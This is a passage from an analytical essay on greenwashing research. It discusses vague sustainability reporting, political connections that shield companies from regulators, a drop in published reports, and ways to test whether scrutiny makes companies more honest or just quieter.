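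In Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds*, the accounting researcher Maximilian Müller makes a similar point. Companies that disclose more also need more text to explain their methods, and Müller worries that concrete information becomes harder to find, not that it disappears. Counting the distinct, checkable facts in each report, including those in tables, could settle the matter. Kim's team plans to publish the text of all the documents, which would make such a count possible.

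Kim's explanation for the pattern is that companies responded quickly where outsiders could easily see a failure, such as not publishing a report or not adopting a well-known reporting framework. Companies moved much less on how specific their reports were and how frank they were about bad news, which are harder to judge. Frameworks had mixed associations with content. Companies that adopted the TCFD guidelines used less promotional language afterwards and disclosed more negative news, but Bingler and colleagues had found vaguer commitments among companies that merely declared support for the same guidelines.

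If this explanation is right, language models might change what companies write by making vague passages as easy to spot as a missing report. Kim's data end in 2023, which is too early to test that. We also can't tell from them whether greater scrutiny made companies more cautious about giving figures, because reports could have become vaguer for many other reasons.

### Companies with friends in government

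A flagged claim can also go without consequences because the people who could act on it don't. Durham University's *Greenwashing firms are scrutinised less if they are in politicians' pockets* (2026) describes research led by Joseph Amankwah-Amoah. He and his colleagues argue that lobbying and political ties can shield companies from regulators and public criticism, since politicians who value their relationship with a company have less reason to expose its claims. The researchers conclude that transparency alone won't be enough and call for independent regulators and tougher penalties.

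The headline is stronger than the evidence. The researchers built a framework from existing literature and case studies, and the university's account contains no estimate of how much less scrutiny connected companies face. The framework is best read as a plausible mechanism that others could test.

Some statistical work also suggests this. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Political connections and greenwashing*, found more greenwashing among politically connected companies listed in China between 2011 and 2020. CMCC's *The more companies lobby, the less they say about the environment* describes a study that linked lobbying to less environmental disclosure, and suggests that companies may substitute influence for openness. Both results are consistent with political protection, but heavy polluters might lobby more and disclose less for other reasons.

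A language model could help test the idea directly. Researchers could run the same model on claims by connected and unconnected companies, have people verify the flags without seeing the companies' names, and count how many verified cases the regulator pursued. If the regulator pursued 30 of 100 cases against unconnected companies and 10 of 100 similar cases against connected ones, that would be evidence that connected companies face less scrutiny. None of these three studies made that comparison.

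### How to tell honesty from silence

Some companies appear to be publishing less, but the evidence is mixed. *Sustainability Reporting* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, cites a count by the Conference Board, a business research group. It found that 52% fewer companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, issued sustainability reports in the first half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Some companies may have published later in the year instead, and the post lists uncertainty about regulation and changes in US government policy among the possible reasons for the drop. Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026) reports that leading US companies continued to publish in 2026. Neither source is evidence of greenhushing, since they don't show why any company stopped publishing.

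Removing false claims is worthwhile even if emissions stay the same, because customers stop paying for benefits they don't get. It can also give companies a reason to cut emissions. Suppose cleaner cement costs €5 more per tonne to make, and buyers will pay €8 more for cement they believe is cleaner. While false claims go unpunished, Corvane can collect the €8 without spending the €5. If it can make only true claims, Corvane has to make cleaner cement to get the premium, which earns it an extra €3 per tonne.

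But if companies become afraid to make any claim, buyers can't identify the cleaner cement and the premium disappears. A maker that has already spent the €5 can't recover it. Scrutiny that discourages true claims as well as false ones could therefore weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

Researchers could test whether scrutiny makes companies more honest or just leads them to say less. They could check a set of claims made before the scrutiny began against permits and emissions registers, then see which ones companies still make two years later. If companies have dropped 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, the scrutiny has mostly improved honesty. If they have dropped 60% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones, they are mostly saying less.

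Conduct changes more slowly than wording, but there should be early signs of change. If Corvane cancelled the two coal-fired kilns planned for 2031, its investment plan would change years before the decision affected its emissions. Researchers could look for such changes in budgets, equipment orders and permit applications. When they measure emissions, they should follow each plant rather than each company, so that selling two old kilns to a competitor doesn't count as a cut.

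Even then, companies that improved might have done so without the flag. A regulator could test for this by checking a large group of companies with the same tool and choosing at random which ones to contact first. It probably couldn't contact them all at once. A delay of a year or two for the second group would be enough to compare wording and investment plans. Comparing emissions would take a longer delay and many more companies. With the spread of 20 points assumed earlier, the regulator would need about 1,600 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point cut.
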